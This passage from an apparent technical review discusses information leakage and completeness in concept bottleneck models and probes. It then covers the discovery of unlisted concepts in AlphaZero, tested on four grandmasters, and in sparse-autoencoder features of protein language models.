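In another test, Park made the concepts meaningless by giving each image the concept labels of another image chosen at random, then retrained the models. A model that answers through its concepts should then do no better than guessing, which gives an accuracy of 1% on these photographs of 100 kinds of object. A hard model got 1%. A "label-free" model, which gets its concept scores from software that matches images with text, got 65.3%, compared with 64.8% with the proper concepts, so their meaning contributed nothing to its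 accuracy. This is probably because its 892 continuous scores can together describe an image well enough to classify it, even if no single score means anything.

*Measuring What Matters* tests whether concept scores carry extra information, using pictures of artificial robots. When software had supplied the concept labels for training, correcting a model's concept scores lowered its accuracy from 72% to 54%. The researchers then rounded the model's original scores to 0 or 1. This left every yes-or-no answer about a concept the same, yet accuracy fell by a similar amount, so the model must have been using the fine differences that rounding removes. When the concept labels came from the rule that generated the data, correcting the scores raised accuracy from 84.5% to 92%. The rounding test needs neither an expert nor retraining, so there is little reason to skip it.

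Leakage can also make a model more accurate than its concepts should allow. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) defines leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds that of the best possible predictor given the true concepts. The clearest case is in *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026), where one dataset has 158 kinds of object but only 40 listed parts. A predictor given the true parts is right about 12% of the time, but three soft models were right 71% to 75% of the time. They identified the parts with 98% to 99% accuracy, so their concept scores looked normal. The hard models were right 9% to 10% of the time and leaked almost nothing by the normalised measure.

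One of those three soft models used Almudévar and colleagues' own remedy, which penalises any variation in a score that the true concept doesn't explain. The model still reached 72%, about 60 points above what the parts allow, so the penalty was too weak, at least at the strength that Alshami and colleagues used. Kalampalikis and colleagues instead propose letting each answer depend only on the concepts that an expert has linked to it. This prevents information from reaching the answer through irrelevant concepts, but a permitted score could still carry extra information.

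Surplus accuracy cannot reveal leakage when the true concepts are enough to determine the answer. The model that lost 67 points on the coloured shapes had no surplus, because the true concepts alone already allowed 100% accuracy.

Rounding doesn't fully prevent leakage either. Makonnen and colleagues cite earlier work that found less leakage, but still some, in models with rounded scores. A rounded score can still be wrong, and its mistakes can carry information about something else. If a model wrongly marks narrowing as present only in knees that look bad for other reasons, its score will predict a high grade better than true narrowing does. Joint training can reward such mistakes but independent training doesn't, which is why Parisini and colleagues treat their hard models as free of leakage.

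### When low leakage is no success

A low value means little if the answer doesn't come from the scores that were measured. Concept embedding models, introduced in 2022, give the head a vector for each concept instead of a single number. The model computes one vector for "present" and one for "absent" from the image, and blends them according to the concept's probability *p*:

*v* = *p* *v*₊ + (1 − *p*) *v*₋

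Parisini and colleagues found that giving the concepts more weight in training eliminated leakage from the probabilities, which are the numbers a user sees. Anyone who measured only the probabilities would report a success. But the head uses the vectors, and these came to contain more and more information about other concepts. In effect, the model predicts the answer from the image and displays the concepts next to it. In earlier work that Parisini and colleagues cite, removing up to 90% of the bird concepts left such a model's accuracy essentially unchanged.

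Such a model may even respond well to corrections. During training, its designers replace some probabilities with the true values so that it learns to handle an expert's changes. This also lets the model put more information about the answer in the vector that matches the truth than in the other one. An expert who selects the right vector then gives the head that extra information. Parisini and colleagues found signs of this in two of five datasets.

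Until someone corrects a concept, energy-based concept bottleneck models predict the answer from the same encoding of the image that they use to detect the concepts. They don't use the concept scores to predict the answer, so those scores could be free of leakage and still explain nothing about it. *Measuring What Matters* trained one of these models with a concept list that missed some of the robots' foot shapes, then retrained it without the concepts, and its accuracy rose by 8 points.

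The measure can also be zero when a model works out the concepts from the answer. In the bird dataset, the species determines every concept label. A model could recognise the species and then output its concepts, and the scores would reveal no more about the species than the true labels do. Alshami and colleagues tested for this with artificial bird images in which one feature had been swapped for another. Six models trained on the real birds detected the new feature only 28% to 34% of the time, and the absence of the old one 50% to 61% of the time. The artificial images may account for some of the errors, but the pattern fits models that have memorised each species' concepts. The hard models did about as badly as the soft ones, so rounding doesn't help with this problem.

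### Leakage in probes

Almudévar and colleagues' point applies equally to a probe on an ordinary trained model. Training requires the probe's score to predict the concept, but doesn't require it to exclude other information. When other information leaks into the score, it distorts the researcher's conclusions about the model but not the model's answer, because an ordinary model doesn't compute its answer from the probe's score.

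Suppose a collection has 500 knees with osteoarthritis and 500 healthy ones, and the model diagnoses every one correctly. Radiologists find narrowing in 450 of the diseased knees and 50 of the healthy ones. A probe for narrowing that uses only the model's diagnosis would have an AUC of 0.90, and erasing its direction would ruin the diagnosis. The researcher would conclude that the model represents narrowing and relies on it, and both conclusions could be false. The same thing can happen if the probe uses a correlated concept, such as osteophytes, instead of the diagnosis. It can happen even without a flaw like the hospital marker that tilted a direction earlier, because narrowing and osteoarthritis really do occur together. This could be why the Harrison.ai model's directions for narrowing and osteoarthritis were so similar.

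The most useful check is to hold the model's answer fixed, by taking only the knees that it calls healthy, and see whether the probe still scores the 50 narrowed ones above the other 450. A probe that detects only the diagnosis would have an AUC of 0.5 here. Matching knees on the model's predicted probability is better than matching on its yes/no answer, because a probe could also be detecting the model's confidence. However, a narrowed knee that gets the same probability as a normal one probably looks healthier in some other way, and matching has the same drawback in chess. To test for a correlated concept, the researcher holds that concept fixed instead of the answer.

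Most of the tests for bottleneck models carry over in some form.

| Test | How it applies to a probe |
|---|---|
| Normalised measure | Works directly, with the model's answer or another concept as the thing revealed |
| Surplus accuracy | Compare how well all the probe scores together predict the answer with how well the true labels do. The model's own accuracy is no guide, because nobody restricted it to the list |
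| Shuffled labels | Shuffle only among cases with the same answer. A probe trained on these labels shows what AUC is possible from the answer alone |
| Rounding | Simplifies the reported score, but leaves the probe's mistakes and the model unchanged |
| Replacing scores with the model's own answers | Requires an edit to the activations |

For that edit, the researcher moves each activation *a* along the probe's direction *d*, which has length 1, to the average position *m* of the group where the probe puts it:

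*a*′ = *a* + (*m* − *d*·*a*) *d*

The probe still classifies the concept as present or absent in the same cases, and only the differences within each group disappear. If many of the model's answers change, and edits of the same size in random directions change few, the later layers were using information along the probe's direction besides whether the concept is present. This information could be the answer, another concept or the severity of the narrowing, so this test works best with graded labels.

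Comparing layers can also help. In the example with 1,000 knees, a probe that reads only the diagnosis has an AUC for narrowing of 0.1 + 0.8 × (its AUC for the diagnosis). If the best diagnosis probe at an early layer reaches an AUC of only 0.6, a narrowing probe at that layer could get no more than about 0.58 by reading the diagnosis. If it gets 0.85, most of its score must come from other information, though that could still be about osteophytes rather than narrowing.

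## What can be concluded when the list is incomplete?

The list of knee findings in *Concept Bottleneck Models* leaves out cysts, calcium deposits and bone loss. Leaving out cysts does no harm if they appear only in knees whose other findings already determine the grade. But if a cyst provides information about the grade that the ten listed findings don't, the list is incomplete.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, writes the condition for a complete list as

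*I*(answer; input | concepts) ≈ 0

If a list of concepts is complete, someone who knew the true value of every concept on it would learn almost nothing more about the answer from the input. A complete list doesn't have to predict the answer perfectly. If radiologists disagree about a knee's grade for reasons that aren't visible in the X-ray, neither the concepts nor the X-ray can determine the grade.

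"The answer" can mean the correct answer or the model's answer, and a list can be complete for one but not the other. For the model that reports a collapsed lung whenever it detects a chest drain, a list of the radiological signs might be complete for the diagnosis yet explain little of what the model does. If a knee grader used only joint space, a list with that one entry would fully explain its output but would be a poor guide to grading knees.

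An incomplete list can still provide evidence that a model depends on a particular concept. For example, blanking out the joint-space measurements ruined one knee-grading model's ability to recognize severe cases, which is evidence that it depended on those measurements. But showing that a model relies only on the listed concepts requires a list that is complete for that model.

### A score for completeness

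Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a way to measure how nearly complete a list is for a given model. They score each input on the listed concept directions and train a small network to turn those scores back into an activation. The model's own later layers then compute an answer from the rebuilt activation. The completeness score is

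(accuracy from concept scores − chance) / (model's usual accuracy − chance)

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, predictions from the concept scores alone are right 78% of the time, and guessing is right 50% of the time. The completeness score is then (78 − 50)/(90 − 50) = 0.70.

The missing 0.30 could come from a valid concept that nobody listed, such as cysts, or from a shortcut, such as a hospital's marker. It could also come from listed concepts that the probes measure poorly. To check for this, a team can predict the answer from the experts' labels instead of the concept scores. If the labels give 86% accuracy, the completeness score rises to 0.90, so most of the shortfall came from poor measurement. If they give less than 78%, the concept scores probably contain leaked information, and 0.70 was too high.

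The size of the gap is a poor guide to how many concepts are missing. Yeh and colleagues give an example in which each concept is present half the time, independently of the others, and the answer is "yes" when an odd number of them are present. Someone who knows all the concepts is always right but could only guess if one were missing, so a single omission lowers the score from 1 to 0. They also point out that ten concepts can each have a high TCAV score and still be far from enough to explain a model's predictions.

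Yeh and colleagues divide the credit among concepts by averaging how much each one raises the completeness score when it is added, over all possible orders of adding them. In the odd-number example with two concepts, whichever is added first raises the score by 0 and whichever is added second raises it by 1, so each gets 0.5.

The completeness score can be 1 even when the rebuilt answers differ from the model's, because both accuracies are measured against the correct answer. For example, the drain detector and the lung-edge detector described earlier were equally accurate but failed on different patients. If the concept scores for the drain detector reproduced the lung-edge detector's answers instead, the completeness score would still be 1. A team should also report how often the rebuilt answers match the model's own. It should repeat the calculation with the same number of random directions,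 since a large enough set of directions preserves most of an activation even if none of them means anything.

*Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) advises users to label more concepts when the score is too low, but users can't tell from the score which concepts to label.

### Side channels

When the list is incomplete, the designer of a concept bottleneck model can add a side channel, a path that lets information outside the listed concepts affect the answer. According to Makonnen and colleagues, Havasi and colleagues proposed one in 2022 so that a model could learn the missing information explicitly and keep its concept scores free of it. The simplest kind is a set of unlabelled numbers that the head receives alongside the concept scores. In other models, a second predictor adds its output to the concept-based one, or a network uses the input to select which of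 several logical rules the head will apply.

Leakage measures can miss a side channel completely. The energy-based model in *Measuring What Matters* bypasses its concept scores, yet it had the lowest measured leakage about the answer (0.0017, against 0.0523 for a standard bottleneck model).

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure reliance on the side channel directly. They replace its value with one that doesn't depend on the input, such as the average over the training data, and count how often the model's answer stays the same. If 600 of 1,000 answers stay the same, the score is 0.60. (They give a 95% interval of 58% to 62% for this example, but the inequality they cite gives roughly 56% to 64%.)

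How much the head relies on the side channel is a different question from how much extra information the side channel holds. Suppose a knee grader's head uses only the side channel, which is a single number that could be calculated from the ten findings. The number adds no information to the findings, so the concepts would count as fully complete under an earlier score by Havasi and colleagues. Yet the grade comes entirely from an unlabelled number, and a radiologist can't see how the findings led to it. A side channel could also hold a lot of extra information that the head ignores.

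Debot and Marra's score needs a baseline. If 90% of the knees are healthy and the model classifies every knee as healthy once the side channel is off, about 90% of its answers will stay the same even though the concepts contributed nothing.

When Debot and Marra trained models for accuracy alone, the models relied heavily on their side channels. This happened even when the task was to add two handwritten digits and the concepts were the digits, which determine the sum. Penalising this reliance during training fixed the problem for models with flexible heads. Models with linear heads could be accurate when they depended fully on the side channel, but were very inaccurate when they didn't use it. Heavy use of a side channel therefore doesn't prove that a concept is missing, since here the side channel supplied combinations of listed concepts that the head couldn't compute. On photographs of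 faces, the penalty barely reduced a linear model's accuracy (from 84.94% to 84.75%), and the model's largest weights for predicting "young" moved from unlabelled numbers to concepts such as grey hair.

An ordinary model has no bottleneck, so everything in its activations outside the listed directions works like a side channel. A team could adapt Debot and Marra's test by keeping the part of each activation that lies along the listed directions, setting the rest to its average, and counting how many answers stay the same. But the edited activations may be unlike any the model normally computes, so the disruption alone could change an answer.

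### The case for benign leakage

In a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, Espinosa Zarlenga disagrees with most researchers, who treat leakage as a fault. Experts can rarely list and label everything that bears on a judgement, so most lists are incomplete. A model confined to such a list will often be too inaccurate for anyone to want it. By definition, the true concepts don't contain the missing information, so it has to reach the answer another way. Espinosa Zarlenga counts both side channels and extra information in the concept scores as leakage.

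On this view, leakage is benign if it meets two conditions, sufficiency and localisation. Sufficiency means that the rest of the model's representation contains any information about the answer that is in the input but not in the concepts. Localisation means that the information about each concept is in the part of the representation that changes when an expert corrects that concept. To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training penalty for wrong answers the model gives when every concept has been set to its true value.

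The main experiments use the bird photographs described earlier and vary the number of concepts up to the full 112. Models that limit leakage lost more accuracy as the list got shorter. With 22 concepts, an independently trained model identified 47.6% of the birds. A model trained with the new penalty and a side channel of 500 unlabelled numbers alongside its 22 concept scores identified 73.3%. The two models detected the concepts about equally well, with AUCs of about 0.94, and the second also responded well to corrections.

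Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the models' heads. For a typical species, 4.3 of the five largest weights were the same in both models. Two models that differed only in their random starting point shared 4.5, while a side-channel model trained without the penalty shared 2.0. Espinosa Zarlenga takes this as a strong sign that the leaky model uses concepts much as the other model does.

The largest weights are weak evidence, however, because 500 small weights can together outweigh five large ones. The accuracies also show that the models often disagree, since a 25.7-point lead means that one model is right and the other wrong on at least 25.7% of the images. Turning the side channel off, as Debot and Marra do, would have been a better test.

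It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from missing concepts. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) reports how well a linear classifier performs when given the true concepts, on the birds and on photographs of 50 kinds of animal. The table compares this classifier with a hard model (one with rounded concept scores) and with a network that has no bottleneck.

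| Accuracy | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 85 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True concepts | 100% | 84.9% | 100% | 76.2% |
| Hard model | 69.6% | 47.9% | 92.3% | 68.2% |
| No bottleneck | 68.6% | 64.8% | 92.9% | 92.5% |

For the animals, the short list itself limits accuracy. Even perfect knowledge of the nine concepts gives only 76.2%, well below what the images allow. For the birds, the 22 true concepts would give 84.9%, more than either the network without a bottleneck or Espinosa Zarlenga's leaky model achieves. The hard model does badly mainly because it detects the concepts inaccurately. With 112 overlapping concepts, it can get several wrong and still identify the species, but 22 concepts provide less redundancy. Much of the leakage in the bird experiment may therefore compensate for detection errors, and better concept detection would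 be another remedy. It is hard to say how much detection could improve, because the labels describe the species and can include features that a particular photograph doesn't show.

### Can a reader still reconstruct the decision?

The usual objection to leakage is that someone who sees only the concept scores can no longer work out how the model reached its answer. Almudévar and colleagues hold that leakage makes a model harder to interpret and to correct. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when the list is incomplete, no model can fully explain its predictions, even one without leakage.

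This reply is mistaken because the two kinds of completeness are different. A hard model with 22 concepts often predicts the wrong species, and the concepts can't explain why the right species is right. But they do explain the model's prediction, because anyone with the 22 rounded scores and the head's weights can calculate it. If the model also uses 500 unlabelled numbers, the 22 scores are no longer enough to calculate its prediction.

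Espinosa Zarlenga's better argument is that experts, too, explain their judgements only partly, and that a partial explanation of an accurate model may be more useful than a full explanation of a bad one. That seems right for identifying birds, but it is less convincing for the cancer model described earlier, where a doctor's correction could have hidden effects on the recommended treatment.

Parisini and colleagues advise designers to test the list before building anything, by training several heads on the true concepts, starting with a linear one and moving to more complex ones. A low score from a linear head isn't enough to show that the list is incomplete. In three artificial datasets with complete lists, linear heads reached only 69% to 86% when the true rule wasn't linear. But if even complex heads score poorly, the list is incomplete. The designers should then look for more concepts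 and, if none are available, conclude that the task doesn't suit a concept-based approach with that data.

This order of work is safer for a new medical model. Parisini and colleagues discuss side channels as a possible solution, but warn that a model can rely on one so much that it bypasses the concepts. If a designer accepts leakage anyway, an explicit side channel is better than altered concept scores, because people can switch it off and count the answers that change.

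### Corrections that make the answer worse

Espinosa Zarlenga has since worked with one of Parisini's co-authors on a problem relevant to both positions. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) shows that replacing a wrong concept score with the true value can make the answer worse, even when leakage meets the two conditions for being benign.

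For example, the knee grader from earlier gave one knee a grade of only 1.7 because it scored narrowing as 0.2, although the joint space was clearly narrowed. Suppose the grader also had a side channel that had learned to make up for such mistakes and contributed 1.6. The grade would then be 3.3, which is about right. If a radiologist noticed the 0.2 and changed it to 1, that would add another 1.6. The side channel would still contribute its 1.6, so the grade would rise to 4.9 on a scale that ends at 4.

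Verghese and colleagues prove that the damage has no upper limit when the answer is a number and the penalty is squared error. Their construction satisfies localisation exactly and comes arbitrarily close to sufficiency. The conditions describe where a model stores its information, but not how the head responds to a combination of corrected scores and side-channel values that did not occur in training.

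Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty applies only when every concept has been corrected, but a doctor is more likely to correct two or three. Verghese and colleagues therefore add a second penalty, which applies whenever correcting one more concept raises the model's loss (a score that is higher when its answers are wrong or uncertain). They tested both penalties on the birds, using 80 different lists of 50 concepts and correcting the concepts in 512 random orders.

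| Training | Change in loss after all corrections | Largest rise in loss along the way | Orders with a rise at some point |
|---|---|---|---|
| First penalty only | −0.0019 | 0.0054 | 91.2% |
| Both penalties | Not given here | 0.0004 | 51.4% |

Without either penalty, correcting all 50 concepts raised the loss by 0.0198 on average. The first penalty eliminated this average increase, but in most correction orders there was still a point where the model did worse than before any corrections. Adding the second penalty made these points rarer and the harm at them much smaller. Accuracy before corrections stayed at about 78% throughout.

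The 91.2% includes every rise in the loss, however small, so it is less alarming than it sounds. But the loss is averaged over all the images, so it can fall even when a correction makes the answer worse for many birds or patients.

Harm was also more common when the list explained less of the answer. This also held in artificial data with five listed concepts and up to 15 hidden ones, but there the largest rise along the way didn't depend on how much the hidden concepts mattered. The random orders are another limitation, since a doctor would probably start with the findings that look most obviously wrong.

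### Side channels that respond to corrections

In the knee example, the correction did harm because the side channel stayed at 1.6. Marcou and colleagues built a model whose side channel changes when someone corrects a concept. For each input, the model estimates how its concept scores and side-channel values vary together, using a multivariate normal distribution. With one concept and one side-channel value, the update is

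new value = old value + (covariance / variance of the concept score) × correction

If the covariance divided by the variance is −2, raising narrowing by 0.8 changes the side channel from 1.6 to 1.6 − 2 × 0.8 = 0. The grade stays at 3.3, and it now rests on the right finding. (The real model applies the update before it converts the scores to probabilities, and then turns each one into a 0 or a 1.)

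With 20 side-channel values, this model identified 68.2% of the birds (22 concepts) and 91.8% of the animals (nine concepts). Those results are about 20 and 24 percentage points higher than the hard model's. Correcting all 22 bird concepts raised its accuracy above 90%. The true concepts alone give 84.9%, so the side channel was adding information that the concepts lack.

Training the model to respond to corrections made a large difference. Marcou and colleagues did this with a version of Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty. When they left the penalty out and enlarged the side channel to 500 values, correcting the concepts hardly changed the model's accuracy. With the penalty, the larger model responded to corrections about as well as the small one.

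Marcou and colleagues didn't compare their model with one that had the same penalty and a fixed side channel, so these results don't establish that updating the side channel helps. They also report average accuracy, which could hide the harmful steps that Verghese and colleagues found. On the animal photographs, the first few corrections slightly lowered the average AUC of the concept scores, so an update based on one correct finding can make the model's other findings worse.

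## How are useful concepts found that experts never listed?

A low completeness score can show that a model uses something outside the experts' list, but not what it is. Low probe scores in a model's deep layers, like those Lomasov and colleagues found in chess, have the same limitation. To find out what the model uses, researchers have to extract candidate concepts from its activations, rather than start from the list, and then check whether people can interpret them.

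In the attempt that has gone furthest, grandmasters learned ideas from AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues released a first account in 2023, and *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) gives the final version of the method and results. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* had already found many familiar concepts in the program, mostly by searching for ones chosen in advance.

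### Comparing a chosen line with rejected ones

A researcher normally computes a concept direction from labelled examples, and nobody can label a concept that nobody knows. Schut and colleagues got their contrast from AlphaZero's search program instead. Before each move, the search tries out many lines of play and estimates how well each one turns out. The line that AlphaZero prefers serves as the positive example, and a line that it tried and rejected serves as the negative. If the two have nearly the same value, the preference may be arbitrary, so the researchers ignore that pair. Otherwise they look for a vector *v* that separates the two lines:

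minimise ‖*v*‖₁ subject to *v*·*z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v*·*z*ₜ⁻ for every step *t*

Here *z*ₜ⁺ is the activation at step *t* of the chosen line, *z*ₜ⁻ is the activation at the same step of the rejected line, and ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the numbers in *v*. Keeping that sum small pushes most of the numbers to zero. (A vector of zeros would satisfy the formula as printed, so a working version also needs a minimum gap between the two sides.)

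Suppose the minimum gap is 1, a layer has only two numbers, and the lines last two steps. The first number is 2 higher in the chosen line at both steps. The second number is 1 higher at the first step and 1 lower at the second step. The solution is (0.5, 0), which uses only the number that is higher in the chosen line at both steps.

The researchers reverse the inequality for plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece. They also add rejected lines that branch off from later points in the chosen line, so fewer vectors fit.

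Even so, some vector will nearly always separate the lines of play, because layer 19 of AlphaZero has 16,384 numbers for each position and a few dozen inequalities hardly restrict a vector that long. That vector may reflect only a chance feature of one position, so most of the evidence that it represents a useful concept has to come from the steps that filter out bad candidates.

The choice of positions already filters out some elementary concepts. Schut and colleagues used positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. The stronger version would score about 61% against the weaker one, so both play very well, and the difference between them is unlikely to be elementary.

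### Can a weaker network learn it?

For each candidate vector, the researchers looked for other positions, which they call prototypes of the concept, where the chosen line also scores higher than a rejected one at every step. Some positions will qualify by chance. If a vector were unrelated to the lines and each of five steps were an independent coin toss, one position in 32 would pass. Real steps resemble each other, so chance passes are more likely than that. The researchers therefore tested whether anything could be learned from the prototypes.

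The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, saved partway through training, which could play chess but chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained it on some of the prototypes by minimising

Σ KL(AlphaZero's move probabilities, student's move probabilities)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is 0 when they match. They then counted how often the student chose AlphaZero's move in prototypes that it hadn't seen. Lessons from a much stronger player should help whatever their subject, so for comparison they also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

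Students learned much more from the prototypes. After 50 passes through a small set of them, a student reached a level on unseen prototypes that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary self-play. But these students also improved more on random positions than students trained on random positions did, so part of what they learned was probably general chess skill rather than one particular concept.

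This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates, a figure the paper ties to the choice of student. The filter may have removed many of them because the student already agreed with AlphaZero too often on their prototypes, so the figure is not necessarily the share of ideas that a student tried and failed to learn.

### Is it missing from human games?

The second filter is meant to remove teachable concepts that every grandmaster already knows. Schut and colleagues ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from games between grandmasters through AlphaZero's network. They then calculated the rank of each set of activations, which is the number of independent directions the activations span. For instance, if every activation were a mixture of the same three vectors, the rank would be 3.

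| Layer | AlphaZero's games | Human games | Maximum possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 728 | 730 | 7,616 |
| 19 | 8,269 | 7,857 | 16,384 |
| 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 21 | 88 | 86 | 256 |
| 23 | 6,771 | 6,544 | 16,384 |

At layer 19, AlphaZero's games span 412 more directions than human games (about 5%). The researchers take this as a sign that AlphaZero's games contain concepts that human games lack, and they searched for concepts in layers 19 and 23. They argue that the extra directions don't come from a greater variety of positions, because AlphaZero's games have a slightly lower rank at the input. This isn't quite conclusive, since input rank is a crude measure of variety. Two collections of positions can have the same rank even if the pieces are arranged very differently.

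A larger total also doesn't show which concepts are new, so the filter scores each vector separately:

novelty = (error when rebuilding *v* from human-game directions) − (error when rebuilding *v* from AlphaZero-game directions)

Suppose *v* is (3, 4), the main direction in human games is (1, 0) and the main direction in AlphaZero's games is (0, 1). The human direction can reproduce the 3 but not the 4, which leaves a squared error of 16. AlphaZero's direction misses only the 3, which leaves a squared error of 9. The novelty score is the difference, 7, so AlphaZero's games explain this vector better. The real test uses many directions, the same number from each collection of games, and keeps a vector only if AlphaZero's directions give a smaller error at every number tried.

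The second filter removed 27.1% of the candidates that passed the first. Out of 1,000 candidates, 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

Human games, however, are an imperfect record of what people know. Grandmasters may understand an idea but avoid it because it is risky in a timed game, and vectors for such an idea would pass the filter. The score also measures a difference in degree, so a vector can pass even if human games explain it almost as well.

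### Four grandmasters

The researchers then tried the surviving concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts in three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. In the first phase, they tried to find the best continuation without help. In the second, they saw the same puzzles again along with AlphaZero's lines of play. In the third, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers randomly chose which puzzles went into the first phase and which into the third, and did not tell the players what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept.

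| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players went from solving 13 of 52 positions (25%) to solving 24 of 51 (47%), where solving a position means choosing AlphaZero's move. For the fourth player, the paper gives the improvement as 6%, but the scores imply about 9 percentage points.

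Players improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The standard error must be at least 0.32, because eight gains, three ties and two losses have to produce a net gain of 11 puzzles, so the 0.12 reported in the paper can't be right. The average gain is therefore at most 2.7 standard errors from zero, rather than the seven or so implied by the paper's figure, which still suggests a real improvement. A cruder test that only counts gains and losses gives weaker evidence. If scores on the ten concepts that changed were equally likely to go up or down, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would happen about 11% of the time.

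The players may have improved on the new puzzles without learning the concepts. They may have learned that the answers in this study tend to be quiet and counterintuitive, and searched accordingly. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but reply that players at this level always look for moves that aren't obvious, so such a hint should affect them less than it would affect weaker players. The reply is reasonable, but these players found only a quarter of the moves at first, so a hint could still have helped them a lot.

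A control group of players could study AlphaZero's solutions for one set of concepts and then solve puzzles for another. If they improved as much as the grandmasters did, the gain would come from getting used to AlphaZero's style. The study made this kind of comparison for the student networks but not for the grandmasters, understandably, since few such players exist and each puzzle takes a long time.

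The results from four players support the modest claim that some of the best players in the world can get closer to AlphaZero's choices by studying a handful of examples. But the study is too small to estimate how large the effect is or which concepts people can learn, especially since each player had different concepts. Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept and ask for a larger study.

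### New ideas or new combinations?

In one puzzle, the grandmaster develops a bishop to e3, a natural move. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on g5 and retreats to e3 only after a black pawn moves to h6 to chase it away. The detour's only immediate effect is that pawn move, which matters several moves later, when White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. This looks like a bad trade by the usual piece values, and White would be losing if the pawn had not moved, but the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed and White better.

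In another puzzle for the same concept, White makes a modest queen move to prepare the sacrifice of a pawn in front of White's own king. The grandmaster missed this one too and called the pawn advance "not natural" after seeing the solution. The grandmaster's score on this concept rose from none of four puzzles to two of four.

Players have always provoked weaknesses, improved their pieces and sacrificed material, so no single part of this concept is new. The researchers describe it roughly as a quiet move that improves a piece's position and prepares an unconventional long-term sacrifice, but they admit that it may not be clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common. They also fitted a graph of how the concept's vector relates to vectors for known concepts, which linked it to space (room to manoeuvre) and to recapturing material.

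Schut and colleagues argue that none of this rules out novelty, because any description in words will resemble the existing ideas those words express. They also think a concept can be new because of the positions in which it applies, even if it is related to well-known general ideas. These arguments have some merit, but they make the claim of novelty hard to refute, since a description's resemblance to old ideas would no longer be evidence either way.

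An experiment could test whether existing vocabulary is enough to convey the concept. One group of strong players would get only the description and another only the examples. Both would then try to tell new prototypes of the concept from near misses. If the description worked as well as the examples, existing vocabulary would be enough, and the concept would be a new combination of existing terms. If only the examples worked, they would convey something that the description leaves out.

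Whether a concept is entirely new or combines familiar ideas matters less for a concept inventory, because an inventory can include combinations. A fork combines simpler ideas (one piece, two attacks), and it belongs on any list of chess concepts. If AlphaZero relies on a combination that experts haven't listed, that combination is an unlisted concept even if its parts are familiar.

### Protein features without a label

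Biology has far larger lists of expert concepts than chess. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and curated databases record what the parts of each chain do. But these databases are slow to compile. According to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, one database of short functional patterns, or motifs, held only about 350 as of 2025, because finding each motif requires locating regions that share a function and then aligning them.

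Protein language models learn from sequences alone, by predicting hidden amino acids. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on each of the six layers of a small protein language model, ESM-2-8M. Each autoencoder turned 320 neurons into 10,240 features. They compared these features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database reviewed by human curators, and counted a feature as matching a concept when its F1 score was above 0.5 on two separate sets of proteins.

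In the best layer, 2,548 features matched biological concepts, covering up to 143 of them. Only 46 of the original neurons matched any, and they covered 15. The matches depend on what the model learned. When the researchers shuffled the model's weights and repeated the analysis, no features matched the biological concepts, although hundreds still responded to particular amino acids.

A match with a listed concept can hide an unlisted one, though. One feature is active at only two positions in a domain (a distinct section of a protein) that is hundreds of amino acids long. Its precision is perfect, but its recall is 0.011, so its ordinary F1 score would be about 0.02. Simon and Zou count a domain as found if the feature is active anywhere inside it, which raises both recall and F1 to 1. This is sensible for comparing fine features with coarse labels, but the feature is then labeled with the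 name of the whole domain when it may represent something much more specific that the database doesn't list.

Across the layers, Swiss-Prot concepts account for fewer than 20% of the features. The rest will be a mix of noise and concepts that the database leaves out. To describe features, Simon and Zou gave a 2024 language model information about proteins that activated a feature to different degrees. The model wrote a description of the feature and used it to predict how active the feature would be on other proteins. Over 1,200 features, the median correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.72, and features that matched Swiss-Prot poorly were nearly as easy to describe as the rest. But a description that only named the right protein family could predict well even if the feature tracked one small part of those proteins.

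### A missing label or a missing concept?

Features can also expose gaps in a database. One of Simon and Zou's features marks a single amino acid in a motif called the Nudix box. All but one of the proteins on which it was highly active had the Nudix label in Swiss-Prot. Another database, InterPro, confirmed that the remaining protein has a Nudix motif too, so the feature was correct and Swiss-Prot's curators had omitted the label. A second feature similarly exposed a missing label for a family of protein-cutting enzymes.

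In *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025) automated this search. They matched features against more than 20 sources of annotations and checked whether each feature is active on similar three-dimensional structures in different proteins. They found at least 491 labels missing from CATH, a classification of protein structures.

They also looked at unannotated metagenomic proteins, whose sequences come from environmental samples. Of the 10,240 features, 615 (6%) consistently marked similar structures in these proteins, which let the researchers match at least 8,077 of the proteins to ones that biologists have already characterised. The other 94% may still be meaningful, because a feature can respond to a sequence pattern that has no fixed shape.

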